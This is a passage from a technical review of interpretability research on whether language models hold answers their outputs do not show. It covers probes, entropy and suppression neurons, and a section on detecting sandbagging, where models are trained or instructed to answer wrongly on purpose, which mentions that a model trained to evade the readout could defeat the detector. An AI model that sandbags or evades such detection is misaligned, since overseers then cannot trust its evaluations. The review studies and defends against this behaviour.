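Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, sampling 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama. A smaller test on Qwen3-32B gave 12.5 percent. On 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

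A misplaced cutoff can't explain this result, because K only compares answers to the same question, and raising or lowering all their scores together doesn't change K. Gekhman and colleagues also kept the people and things in the probe's training questions out of the test questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the facts itself. The result is the strongest evidence covered here that models hold factual answers their outputs don't reflect.

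I would not take the 40 percent at face value, however.

The probe was trained on labelled answers, while the output-based scores had no training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. They call their result a lower bound because there may be better ways to read the internals, but there may also be better ways to read the outputs.

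Ranking an answer first also means less than it seems to. In the Volvo example, the probe's top-ranked answer scored 0.465, meaning it was slightly more likely wrong than right. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. It reached 32.0 percent when they added the right answer to the candidates by hand.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, reported that a model's internal states can single out the right answer while the model keeps giving a wrong one. They found that these states are most informative at the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, their probe for errors had an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best output-based score. For Llama 3 8B the figures were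 closer, at 0.83 and 0.79.

But these probes worked only on tasks that needed similar skills. On other tasks, they were no better than scores based on the logits. Such a probe doesn't meet the uniformity condition for a held answer, and its success on trivia is weak evidence that it would work on the case someone is investigating.

A probe for correctness may also respond to something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge. The hidden states for some false answers largely overlap with those for factual answers, and standard detectors miss these errors. A probe may therefore treat a falsehood the model has firmly learned like a fact.

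### How much survives a fair comparison

As expected, a model's internals contain information its answer leaves out. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed models a picture and asked whether a certain object was in it. They could read almost everything they looked for in the residual stream, including the colours of objects the question never mentioned. More surprisingly, much of this information was also in the output. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly reflected things that affected the answer, but the logits of other likely tokens also revealed the object's size and material. A comparison that counts only the chosen word as the output will therefore exaggerate how much is hidden.

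To compare hidden states fairly with output signals, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a classifier on the prompt, the answer text, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers, then measured how much hidden states improved it. When models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, adding hidden states raised the AUC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, though Llama's shrank to 0.039 once the classifier could use the model's full reply.

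The Qwen result on identifiers shows how misleading a probe's score can be by itself. The hidden states alone had an AUC of 0.94, but the output classifier already had 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities from the classifier, the hidden states appeared to add more, but only because the baseline was weaker.

Some of what a probe picks up is already in the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that saw only features of the prompt, such as its wording, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be right by about 3 percentage points at most. They were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, adding 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma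 2 2B. But for Llama 3.2 3B, hidden states added 21 to 25 points to predictions of correctness on two sets of trivia questions.

Kazei could also turn most of Qwen's invented answers into the opening words of a refusal by pushing the hidden state in one direction. Pushing it the other way turned most refusals into invented answers but left the correct answers unchanged. The direction seems to control whether the model attempts an answer, not what it knows. A probe that had learned this direction could easily be mistaken for a detector of hidden knowledge.

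Another way to check is to probe a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly from the hidden states of another model reading the same question. Across their full test sets, this worked about as well as using the model's own states, presumably because models tend to find the same questions hard. The models agreed on about 80 percent of the factual questions. Where they disagreed, using a model's own states was about 5 percent better for facts and no better for mathematics. So these probes detect some private information about factual recall, but most of what they detect is also available from another model's states.

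Before a model states an answer, its hidden states can predict whether that answer will be right better than simple measures of the output can. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. Among replies that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.76. Token probabilities gave 0.52, and a simple word-based classifier given the prompt and those 48 tokens gave 0.64. However, a fine-tuned language model did better than that classifier, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every method that used only the text. The probe's lead therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the text, and a model that hasn't answered yet isn't hiding anything.

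When a probe beats the margin, training a classifier on the outputs with the same labels can therefore show whether the probe still has an advantage. In the studies above, the advantage often shrank to a few points, but it stayed large enough in some cases, such as Llama on trivia, that the check is worth running on the model in question.

### Hiding an answer or not having one

These comparisons assume that the model is trying to answer correctly. A model may instead sandbag, meaning that it gets questions wrong on purpose, for example to appear less capable in a safety test. Its wrong answers can look exactly like those of a model that doesn't know.

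*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test from police work. In this test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto's version, the Probe of Internal Recognition, applies the same method to a language model, using the options of a multiple-choice question.

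It starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each option, Dingeto takes the residual stream at the option's last token, then computes the item-contrast direction:

w = average over known questions of (vector for the right option − mean vector for the wrong options)

For a new question, the method multiplies each option's vector by w and picks the option with the highest score. Because it compares options within one question, anything that affects all their scores equally does not change which one it picks. As few as ten known questions were enough to find a good direction, and a direction found on one dataset worked almost as well on others.

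Dingeto tested this on models that gave wrong answers for different reasons. Some were instructed to answer wrongly, and others were trained to do so unless the prompt contained a trigger or a password. In a "circuit-broken" model, training had disrupted the internal activity behind certain answers. The table shows how often the method found the right option, and how often it did so on questions the models didn't know. Guessing would give 0.25.

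| Condition | Right option found | Same method on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to answer wrongly (eight models) | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| After unlearning | 0.39, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |

The results were best in the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 9B, the figure for instructed wrong answers peaked at layer 24 of 43 and fell back towards the baseline near the output, so a probe on the last layers would have missed most of the increase.

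There is also evidence that the model uses this direction. When Dingeto added it to the residual stream at the tokens of a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 19 percent of the time. Adding random directions led to that choice 0.5 percent of the time, and adding the direction that makes the option's letter a more likely output had no effect. This goes further than showing that a probe can read information from the model's activations, but 19 percent is far from complete control, and a separate test didn't establish that the model needs the direction.

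The method always picks some option, so finding the right one doesn't yet separate hiding from ignorance. To tell them apart, Dingeto subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score of any option. The difference should be large if the model recognizes one option and picks another, and small if it recognizes none. On a Gemma model trained to answer wrongly, this difference distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a classifier using only the model's behaviour, such as its output confidence, and 0.517 for one using only the text.

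An AUC of 0.718 is modest. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of unknown answers as hidden would catch about 32 percent of the hidden ones, compared with 22 percent for the behavioural classifier. That may be enough to show a pattern over hundreds of questions, but it isn't enough to determine whether the model is hiding a particular answer.

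Results were better on the password-locked model (0.89 for the internal score and 0.85 for behaviour). On the circuit-broken model, behaviour did slightly better than the internal score (0.86 against 0.85). Both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which helped the behavioural classifier. In a separate test, behaviour became less informative as the model stated its wrong answers more confidently. The AUC for behaviour fell from 0.99 to 0.68 while the internal score stayed near 0.95, so internal access matters most when a false answer looks like an honest one.

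The method can't show why a model chose the wrong option. Dingeto counts an answer as concealed if the model gets the question right under honest conditions, whatever the order of the options, and wrong in the condition under test. In these experiments the cause was known, because Dingeto or other researchers had built it in. Outside such experiments, a misplaced cutoff would produce the same gap between the recognized option and the chosen one. A model that always picks option A would also trigger the detector on many questions where it recognizes B as correct. The margin check therefore has to come first.

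Unlearning, the last row of the table, is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. After unlearning, the method did hardly better than on questions the model had never known. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge, the method's score on that subject fell to the baseline. Its score on biology also fell, from 0.91 to 0.68, so the damage wasn't confined to the target.

A low reading after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge has left the weights. RMU, the technique Dingeto mainly used, scrambles the model's representations of the unwanted material, and the probe reads those representations. Other researchers have recovered some unlearned knowledge with a little further training. The method also can't be used to distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, since the model has nothing to recognize in either case. An auditor has to know how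 the model performed before unlearning to distinguish the two.

The detector needs that earlier version anyway. Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it requires no separate honest model, but it flags hidden answers using a direction taken from the same model before the sandbagging or unlearning. A developer checking its own unlearning will have that checkpoint, but an outside auditor with only the released model may not. A model trained to evade the readout can also defeat the detector.

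## Final-layer neurons that lower confidence in all tokens

A model's right answer may reach the output with a smaller margin than the researcher expected from the middle layers. One possible cause is a few neurons in the last MLP layer that shrink all the logits together.

These neurons first attracted attention because they had large weights but seemed to have little effect. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large output weights should be doing something useful. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons with the largest weights in a replication of GPT-2 Medium. The neuron ranked fifteenth was in the final layer, yet it had almost no direct effect on the logits. When they set its activation to higher values, the output entropy rose sharply, but the rank of the correct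 token hardly changed. They named it an entropy neuron.

### How a vector the output ignores can shrink the logits

The unembedding matrix responds much more strongly to some directions in the residual stream than to others. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that direction. A vector along a direction with a singular value close to zero has almost no effect on the logits.

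Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop to nearly zero at around the 755th of 768. The remaining dozen or so directions in the residual stream form an effective null space, where a neuron can write without directly changing the logits. This is surprising because the matrix maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to 50,257 logits, so it could use every direction.

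One possible reason is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, one trained with dropout on the residual stream and one without. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. They tested only one pair of small models, and entropy neurons may also form without dropout.

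The final normalization turns this unused space into a confidence control, because its denominator is proportional to the length of the centred vector. Suppose the centred final state has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a null-space vector of length 10 at right angles to it:

new length = √(10² + 10²) = 14.1

The denominator is now 1.41 times as large, so the logits shrink to 1/1.41 = 0.71 of their former values. A margin of 2 between "yes" and "no" becomes 1.41, and the probability of "yes" drops from 88 to 80 percent. Halving the logits would require an added vector 1.73 times as long as the original state.

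These neurons shrink all the logits by the same factor, which lowers confidence in "yes" without making "no" the more likely answer. GPT-2 allows a small exception because its normalization, LayerNorm, adds a learned offset after the division. The offset gives each token a fixed advantage or disadvantage that doesn't shrink with the rest of its logit, so it could change the answer when the two are very close. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, has no offset.

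The effect also depends on what the null space already contains. If the state has a null-space part of length 10 and the neuron adds 10 in the opposite direction, the two cancel, the denominator shrinks and confidence rises. This may explain why Gurnee and colleagues found a second neuron, pointing almost exactly opposite to the first, that lowered entropy, and why raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy too. They cautioned that forcing a neuron to fixed values doesn't prove that the model normally uses it to control uncertainty.

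### Finding the neurons and measuring their effect

The usual way to search for entropy neurons is to look for a low LogitVar, which measures how much a neuron's direct effect varies between tokens:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (uₜ · w) / (|uₜ| |w|)

Here w is the neuron's vector of output weights and uₜ is the unembedding row for token t. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A suppression neuron, which lowers the logits of a particular set of tokens, has clearly negative cosines for those tokens and near-zero cosines for the rest, so its LogitVar is relatively high. An entropy neuron has nearly the same cosine for every token, and shifting all logits by the same amount does not change the softmax output.

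The null-space fraction measures how much of the neuron's output the unembedding nearly ignores:

ρ = |V₀ᵀw| / |w|

V₀ holds the k directions with the smallest singular values, so the numerator is the length of w's component in the null space. In GPT-2 Small, with k = 12, a random direction would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. The six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues selected wrote almost entirely into the null space.

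Where the null space begins is partly a matter of judgement. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) counted 40 null-space directions in GPT-2 and 96 out of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

To find out how much of a neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the neuron at its average activation and measured the change in log loss. They did this once with the denominator free to change and once with it held at its original value:

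TE (total effect) = average of |original loss − loss with the neuron fixed|

DE (direct effect) = the same average with the denominator held constant

share through LayerNorm = 1 − DE/TE

If the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, the share is 80 percent. It isn't a true share, because both effects are averages of absolute changes, so the direct and LayerNorm effects need not sum to the total. If those two effects act in opposite directions, the direct effect can exceed the total effect, which makes the share negative.

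In GPT-2 Small, on 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects differed a lot for the six entropy neurons but hardly at all for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The share of the effect that went through LayerNorm was about 80 percent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma 2B. The entropy neurons in those last two models also have a considerable direct effect on the logits, so we can be less confident that they preserve the ranking.

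Entropy neurons are easy to miss because a common shortcut for finding the component behind an answer makes them appear to have almost no effect. The shortcut multiplies each component's output by the unembedding while holding the LayerNorm denominator constant. It is also inaccurate for other components. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that the shortcut's average error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small was about half the size of the true effect.

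A researcher who suspects that entropy neurons are involved can ablate them and compare how the margins between several unrelated pairs of tokens change. If the neurons act through the denominator, all the margins should grow by about the same factor. If only the margin for "yes" grows, their effect is more specific.

### A small cost on correct predictions and fewer expensive errors

Stolfo and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer). They clipped it, resetting its activation to the average whenever it rose higher. Clipping slightly reduced the loss on correct predictions but sharply increased it on some confident errors. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity kept the loss from spiking. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect.

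In the yes-or-no example, reducing the margin from 2 to 1.41 raises the log loss by 0.09 when "yes" is right and lowers it by 0.50 when "yes" is wrong. The reduction therefore lowers the average loss only if "yes" is wrong more than about 15 percent of the time. When a well-calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 88 percent, "yes" is wrong only 12 percent of the time, so shrinking the logits would make the model's forecasts slightly worse. An entropy neuron improves calibration only if the model would otherwise be overconfident.

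Repeated text is easier to predict, so a language model should be more confident when it sees it. Attention heads known as induction heads find the previous occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues ran duplicated 100-token passages from the web through GPT-2 Small. Loss and entropy fell during the second copy, as expected, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

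Clipping neuron 11.2378 to its average value from the first copy lowered entropy in the second copy by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. On ordinary web text with naturally repeated six-token phrases, entropy fell by at most 20 percent, so the larger figure comes from an extreme case.

They also tested what activates the neuron. Disabling the strongest induction head, by making it attend only to the start of the text, cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. They then replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, which removed the information about which token it was copying. The activation fell only to about 8. The neuron seems to respond mainly to repetition, whatever the text is about.

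That is useful evidence about concealment, because a component that hides a topic has to respond to it, but it covers only one small model and one kind of input. A similar test on sensitive and neutral questions would show whether an entropy neuron is more active on the sensitive ones, and whether the model's uncertainty about the answers explains any difference.

### Token frequency neurons

When a model has little idea what comes next, a sensible fallback is to predict tokens according to how common they are. Token frequency neurons adjust how close the output is to this fallback. Stolfo and colleagues discovered them in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurred. They defined a frequency direction across the vocabulary:

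v(t) = log frequency of token t − average log frequency of all tokens

A token frequency neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of v from the logits. Repeating the comparison of total and direct effects, but holding the logits' component along v constant instead of the denominator, measures how much of a neuron's effect works this way. By this measure, some neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small depended substantially on v.

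Such a neuron can change the answer because, unlike a change in the denominator, it affects common and rare tokens differently. If "no" is three times as common as "yes", its value of v is 1.10 higher, and adding half of v to the logits reduces the margin for "yes" by 0.55. If the margin was 0.3, the model now answers "no". So when a rare answer loses to a common one in the last layer, it is worth repeating the test with answer words of similar frequency before concluding that the model is suppressing the answer.

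In Pythia 410M, for example, higher activation of neuron 23.417 on ordinary text brings the output closer to the token frequencies, lowers confidence and increases the loss on correct predictions. The neuron makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. The model apparently predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so this shift moves its output towards the true frequencies.

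Clipping the same neuron on repeated text raised entropy, so in that setting the neuron makes the model more confident. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes entropy and token frequency neurons as serving a calibration function. This fairly summarizes their typical effect, but a researcher still has to check the log loss on each topic.

### Taking the normalization away

Baroni and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the changing denominator with a fixed average, one normalization layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each removal. On filtered test text, the final models' log loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best versions with LayerNorm.

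In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of three entropy neurons increased the loss. Ablating the same neurons in a version without LayerNorm had no effect. In a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm, the effect was much weaker than in the original, so fine-tuning alone had already reduced the neurons' influence.

This result partly follows from the setup, since a vector in the null space can't do much if the denominator never changes. But the neurons could also have had a substantial direct effect on the logits, and in this model they didn't.

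The model without LayerNorm was also more confident and less well calibrated. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its expected calibration error was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large to have come from the disabled neurons alone. The attention and MLP layers also received inputs that were no longer normalized, which may have damaged other ways of regulating confidence.

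Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found the same mechanism in Gemma 2 2B by starting from sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons. These are networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a small number of directions chosen from a large set. A few of these directions lay largely in the null space. Removing one opposing pair from the residual stream lowered the output entropy, but by much less when the denominator was frozen.

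Other directions in the null space had hardly any effect on entropy, so a high null-space fraction doesn't by itself show that a direction controls confidence. The study extends the finding to a different model and method, but it isn't an independent replication because it shares several researchers, including Stolfo, with the original work on entropy neurons.

### The same neurons before and after post-training

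Chat models are often less well calibrated than their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) tested whether entropy neurons could explain this by comparing base models with post-trained ones, which had gone through instruction tuning and, in some cases, further training on human preferences. In each model, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten of those with the lowest LogitVar.

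Across five comparisons in the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families, eight to ten of the ten entropy neurons were the same before and after post-training. The shared neurons also had almost the same balance of weight size and LogitVar. Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They compared the neurons' weights but didn't compare their activations or ablate them. Post-training could leave these neurons' weights unchanged but alter earlier layers so that the neurons become more active on certain prompts.

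The result makes it unlikely that post-training built these neurons to produce a newly learned behaviour. If a base model answers a question confidently and the chat version answers it hesitantly, the cause may be a change in what activates the existing entropy neurons, or something else. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running both models on the same questions, recording the neurons' activations and ablating the neurons in each model.

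Post-training changed how Llama-3.1-8B represents refusal much more than it changed the weights of the model's entropy neurons. Du and colleagues also compared the directions in the residual stream that lead the base and instruct versions to refuse requests. Adding the instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse all the harmless requests in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 percent of them.

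### When ablating the neurons changes the answer

If entropy neurons only rescaled the logits, ablating them would almost never change the most likely answer. Tighidet and colleagues tested this on prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy" from the context, answer "France" from its training, or answer something else. They ablated the entropy neurons by fixing them at their average activations, then did the same to 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

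The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to copying the context, grouped by the kind of answer the model gave before ablation. The figures for random neurons are in brackets.

| Model | Switched from another answer | Switched from the learned answer | All answers that changed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.5 |
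| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) | 0.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.5 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. In Phi-1.5, for example, ablating these neurons turned 2.5 percent of the answers that matched neither source into copies of the context, compared with 0.3 percent when random neurons were ablated. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating entropy neurons caused more changes overall than ablating about 98 or 99 percent of the random sets. The result was weaker in Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, where it caused more changes than around 92 percent of the random sets.

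They also suggest that the neurons favour learned knowledge over the context, but the table gives only limited support for this. Mistral-7B is the only model in which learned answers switched to copied ones clearly more often than in the random sets. In three of the models, they switched less often. Most of the evidence comes from answers that matched neither source, and no more than 1 percent of all answers changed type in any model.

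Near ties are one plausible explanation, because even a small direct effect can reverse the order of two tokens whose logits are almost equal. If this is the cause, the answers that changed should be those with the smallest margins before ablation. A change in an answer with a large margin would be much harder to explain by simple rescaling.

The results also depend on the value at which the neurons are fixed. In Llama-3-8B, fixing them at their averages changed 0.5 percent of answers, but fixing them at very high values changed 99.5 percent. Such values can push a network into states it rarely or never enters, so the second figure is weak evidence about the neurons' normal role. Still, it shows that a component that mostly controls confidence can disrupt the answers when set to extreme values.

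Researchers may also be using different definitions of entropy neurons. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons with a low LogitVar and a high null-space fraction, and found that those in Llama-3-8B had relatively small output weights. Du and colleagues considered only neurons with large weights, so in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B they may have left out the kind of neuron that affected copying. Their finding that entropy neurons survive post-training may not apply to those neurons.

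### Correct answers that look uncertain

The most recent of these tests replaces artificial repetition with a common practical task, answering questions from a supplied document. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of three models, using questions that the models answered correctly while copying heavily from the text. This made the entropy neurons less active, while ablating random heads had almost no effect on them.

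They also ablated the 30 neurons with the lowest LogitVar. Entropy fell in all three models, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. The induction heads thus raise the probability of the correct answer but also activate neurons that make the model less certain. The first effect is stronger overall, since ablating the heads raised entropy.

This is a harmless gap between what a model has worked out and how confident it appears. The model finds the answer in the document and copies it, while its last layer lowers its confidence. An investigator who sees only the lowered confidence could mistake it for reluctance to answer, and software that uses entropy to detect made-up answers may reject a correct one.

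To correct for this, Kuleshova and colleagues reduced the uncertainty score when the induction heads were active. On long answers to web search questions, this raised the AUC for detecting unsupported answers from 0.65 to 0.72 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.62 to 0.73 for Llama-2-13B. For short conversational answers, there was little or no improvement over average entropy.

The better scores don't prove that entropy neurons caused the original errors. Induction-head activity alone distinguished supported from unsupported answers with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.73, so adding it could improve the scores even if entropy neurons didn't cause the errors. The ablations are better evidence for the mechanism, though they don't show how many of the false alarms it explains.

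None of these experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the largest model in Stolfo and colleagues' original study had 7 billion. The model that answered "no" when asked about a planted concept has 32 billion, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Attributing a late loss of confidence in such a model to entropy neurons would require finding those neurons in that model and ablating them.

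## Components that push down particular tokens

Entropy neurons shrink all the logits together, so they seldom change which answer ranks first. Other components lower the logits of particular tokens, which can change the answer. These components are common, and they act on years, brackets and ordinary words as well as on answers anyone might want to hide. So when one lowers the right answer's logit just before the output, that doesn't by itself show that the model is hiding the answer, though it looks a lot like hiding.

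### Suppression neurons

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output weights gives the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons by how these effects are distributed across the vocabulary. A suppression neuron hardly affects most tokens but strongly lowers the logits of a small, related set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A prediction neuron raises the logits of such a set, for example the years from 1700 to 2050. A partition neuron divides the whole vocabulary, for instance by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

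Two statistics identify suppression neurons. If e is the effect on a token, m the average effect and s the standard deviation, then:

skew = average over all tokens of ((e − m) / s)³

kurtosis = average over all tokens of ((e − m) / s)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme values, and skew is negative when those values lie below the average. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and a neuron lowers ten of them by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Its kurtosis is 98 and its skew is −9.8, compared with 3 and 0 for a bell curve. A neuron that raises the same ten tokens by 1 has the same kurtosis but a skew of +9.8.

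Gurnee and colleagues applied this test to five versions of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random start. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, then gave way abruptly to suppression neurons at the very end. Five Pythia models showed a similar pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is especially active just before a year. They think it activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons, each with its own errors, combine into a better calibrated estimate. This explanation fits the activations, but they didn't test it by ablating the suppression neurons and measuring the log loss.

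Suppression neurons, like entropy neurons, may raise the model's loss when its guess is correct and lower it by more when the guess is wrong. An investigator who tests only questions where the suppressed answer is correct would then see only the increase.

### Sharpening in the last layers

Lad and colleagues counted these neurons in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most common about 85 percent of the way through the layers. Suppression neurons then outnumbered them and were densest in the final layers of every model. In the Phi models, suppression neurons made up about a quarter of a layer, at least three times the density in the other two families.

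Lad and colleagues call this last stage "residual sharpening" because they think it removes features that the model no longer needs for choosing the next token. In some models, including some of the Pythia ones, entropy rises in the last layers, so the model becomes less confident despite the stage's name. Suppression can raise or lower confidence, because lowering the runners-up makes the top token more probable and lowering the top token spreads the probability out. These entropy figures come from the logit lens, and Lad and colleagues didn't ablate the suppression neurons separately, so other components may account for part of the change.

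They also trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing", using the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and predicted "ing" about as well as the model did. A probe can therefore detect an answer from a neuron that is pushing that answer down. The neuron is active because the answer is plausible, so its activity doesn't show that the model had settled on that answer.

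Most of these models are several years old. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined 12 newer models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models. They compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to reinforce what they detected, while those in the last layers tended to reduce it. In GPT-2, the neurons that reduce what they detect are instead mostly in the early layers.

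The newer models also make it harder to label a neuron from its weights. They use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation reverses the neuron's effect on every token. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that lowers "again" in some contexts, often where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". The same neuron raises "again" after words such as "once", where it is a natural continuation. A researcher therefore needs the neuron's activation on the particular prompt as well as its weights.

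Layers before the last few also write against earlier content. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, all but GPT-2 and Phi, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 would mean they were unrelated and −1 would mean complete reversal. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and occurred on nearly all tokens, especially numbers, dates and punctuation. In OLMo 7B it appeared during pretraining, before any instruction tuning. In most current families, then, it is normal for a component to oppose an earlier one.

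### Copy suppression, step by step

Attention heads can suppress tokens too. The best understood example is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the second-to-last layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain it with the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
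3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights show that this is a general rule. McDougall and colleagues fed the head one token at a time and found that, for 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token put that token's own logit among the ten the head lowered most. For 96 percent of tokens, a prediction of the token made the head attend to it more than to any other token.

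To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5 percent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Then they measured how far the model's probabilities moved from the original, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

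share explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head / divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

If fully ablating the head changes the output by 0.0100 and replacing it with the stripped-down version changes it by 0.0023, the stripped-down version accounts for 77 percent of the head's effect. The measured figure on web text was 76.9 percent. That is an unusually complete explanation of a language model component, though it leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained.

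The head improves GPT-2's predictions, but only slightly on average. The mean log loss was between 3.03 and 3.05 with or without it. Half of the benefit came from 5 percent of predictions, and 80 percent of a sample of those were cases of copy suppression. The head also raises entropy and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues suggest that it may have formed to reduce overconfidence, or to correct simpler heads that copy too readily, in which case the better calibration could be a side effect.

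*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) supports the second explanation. It tracks how Pythia models handle prompts with a repeated name over the course of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, copying hurt accuracy most at around step 2,000, when the head that would later suppress the name was still almost inactive. By step 3,000, that head was giving the repeated name 85 percent of its attention and lowering the name's logit. This order fits the explanation, but the measurements don't show that copying caused the head to develop.

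Suppression doesn't always lower confidence. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers, trained to sort lists, in which copy-suppressing heads slightly increased confidence in the correct answer.

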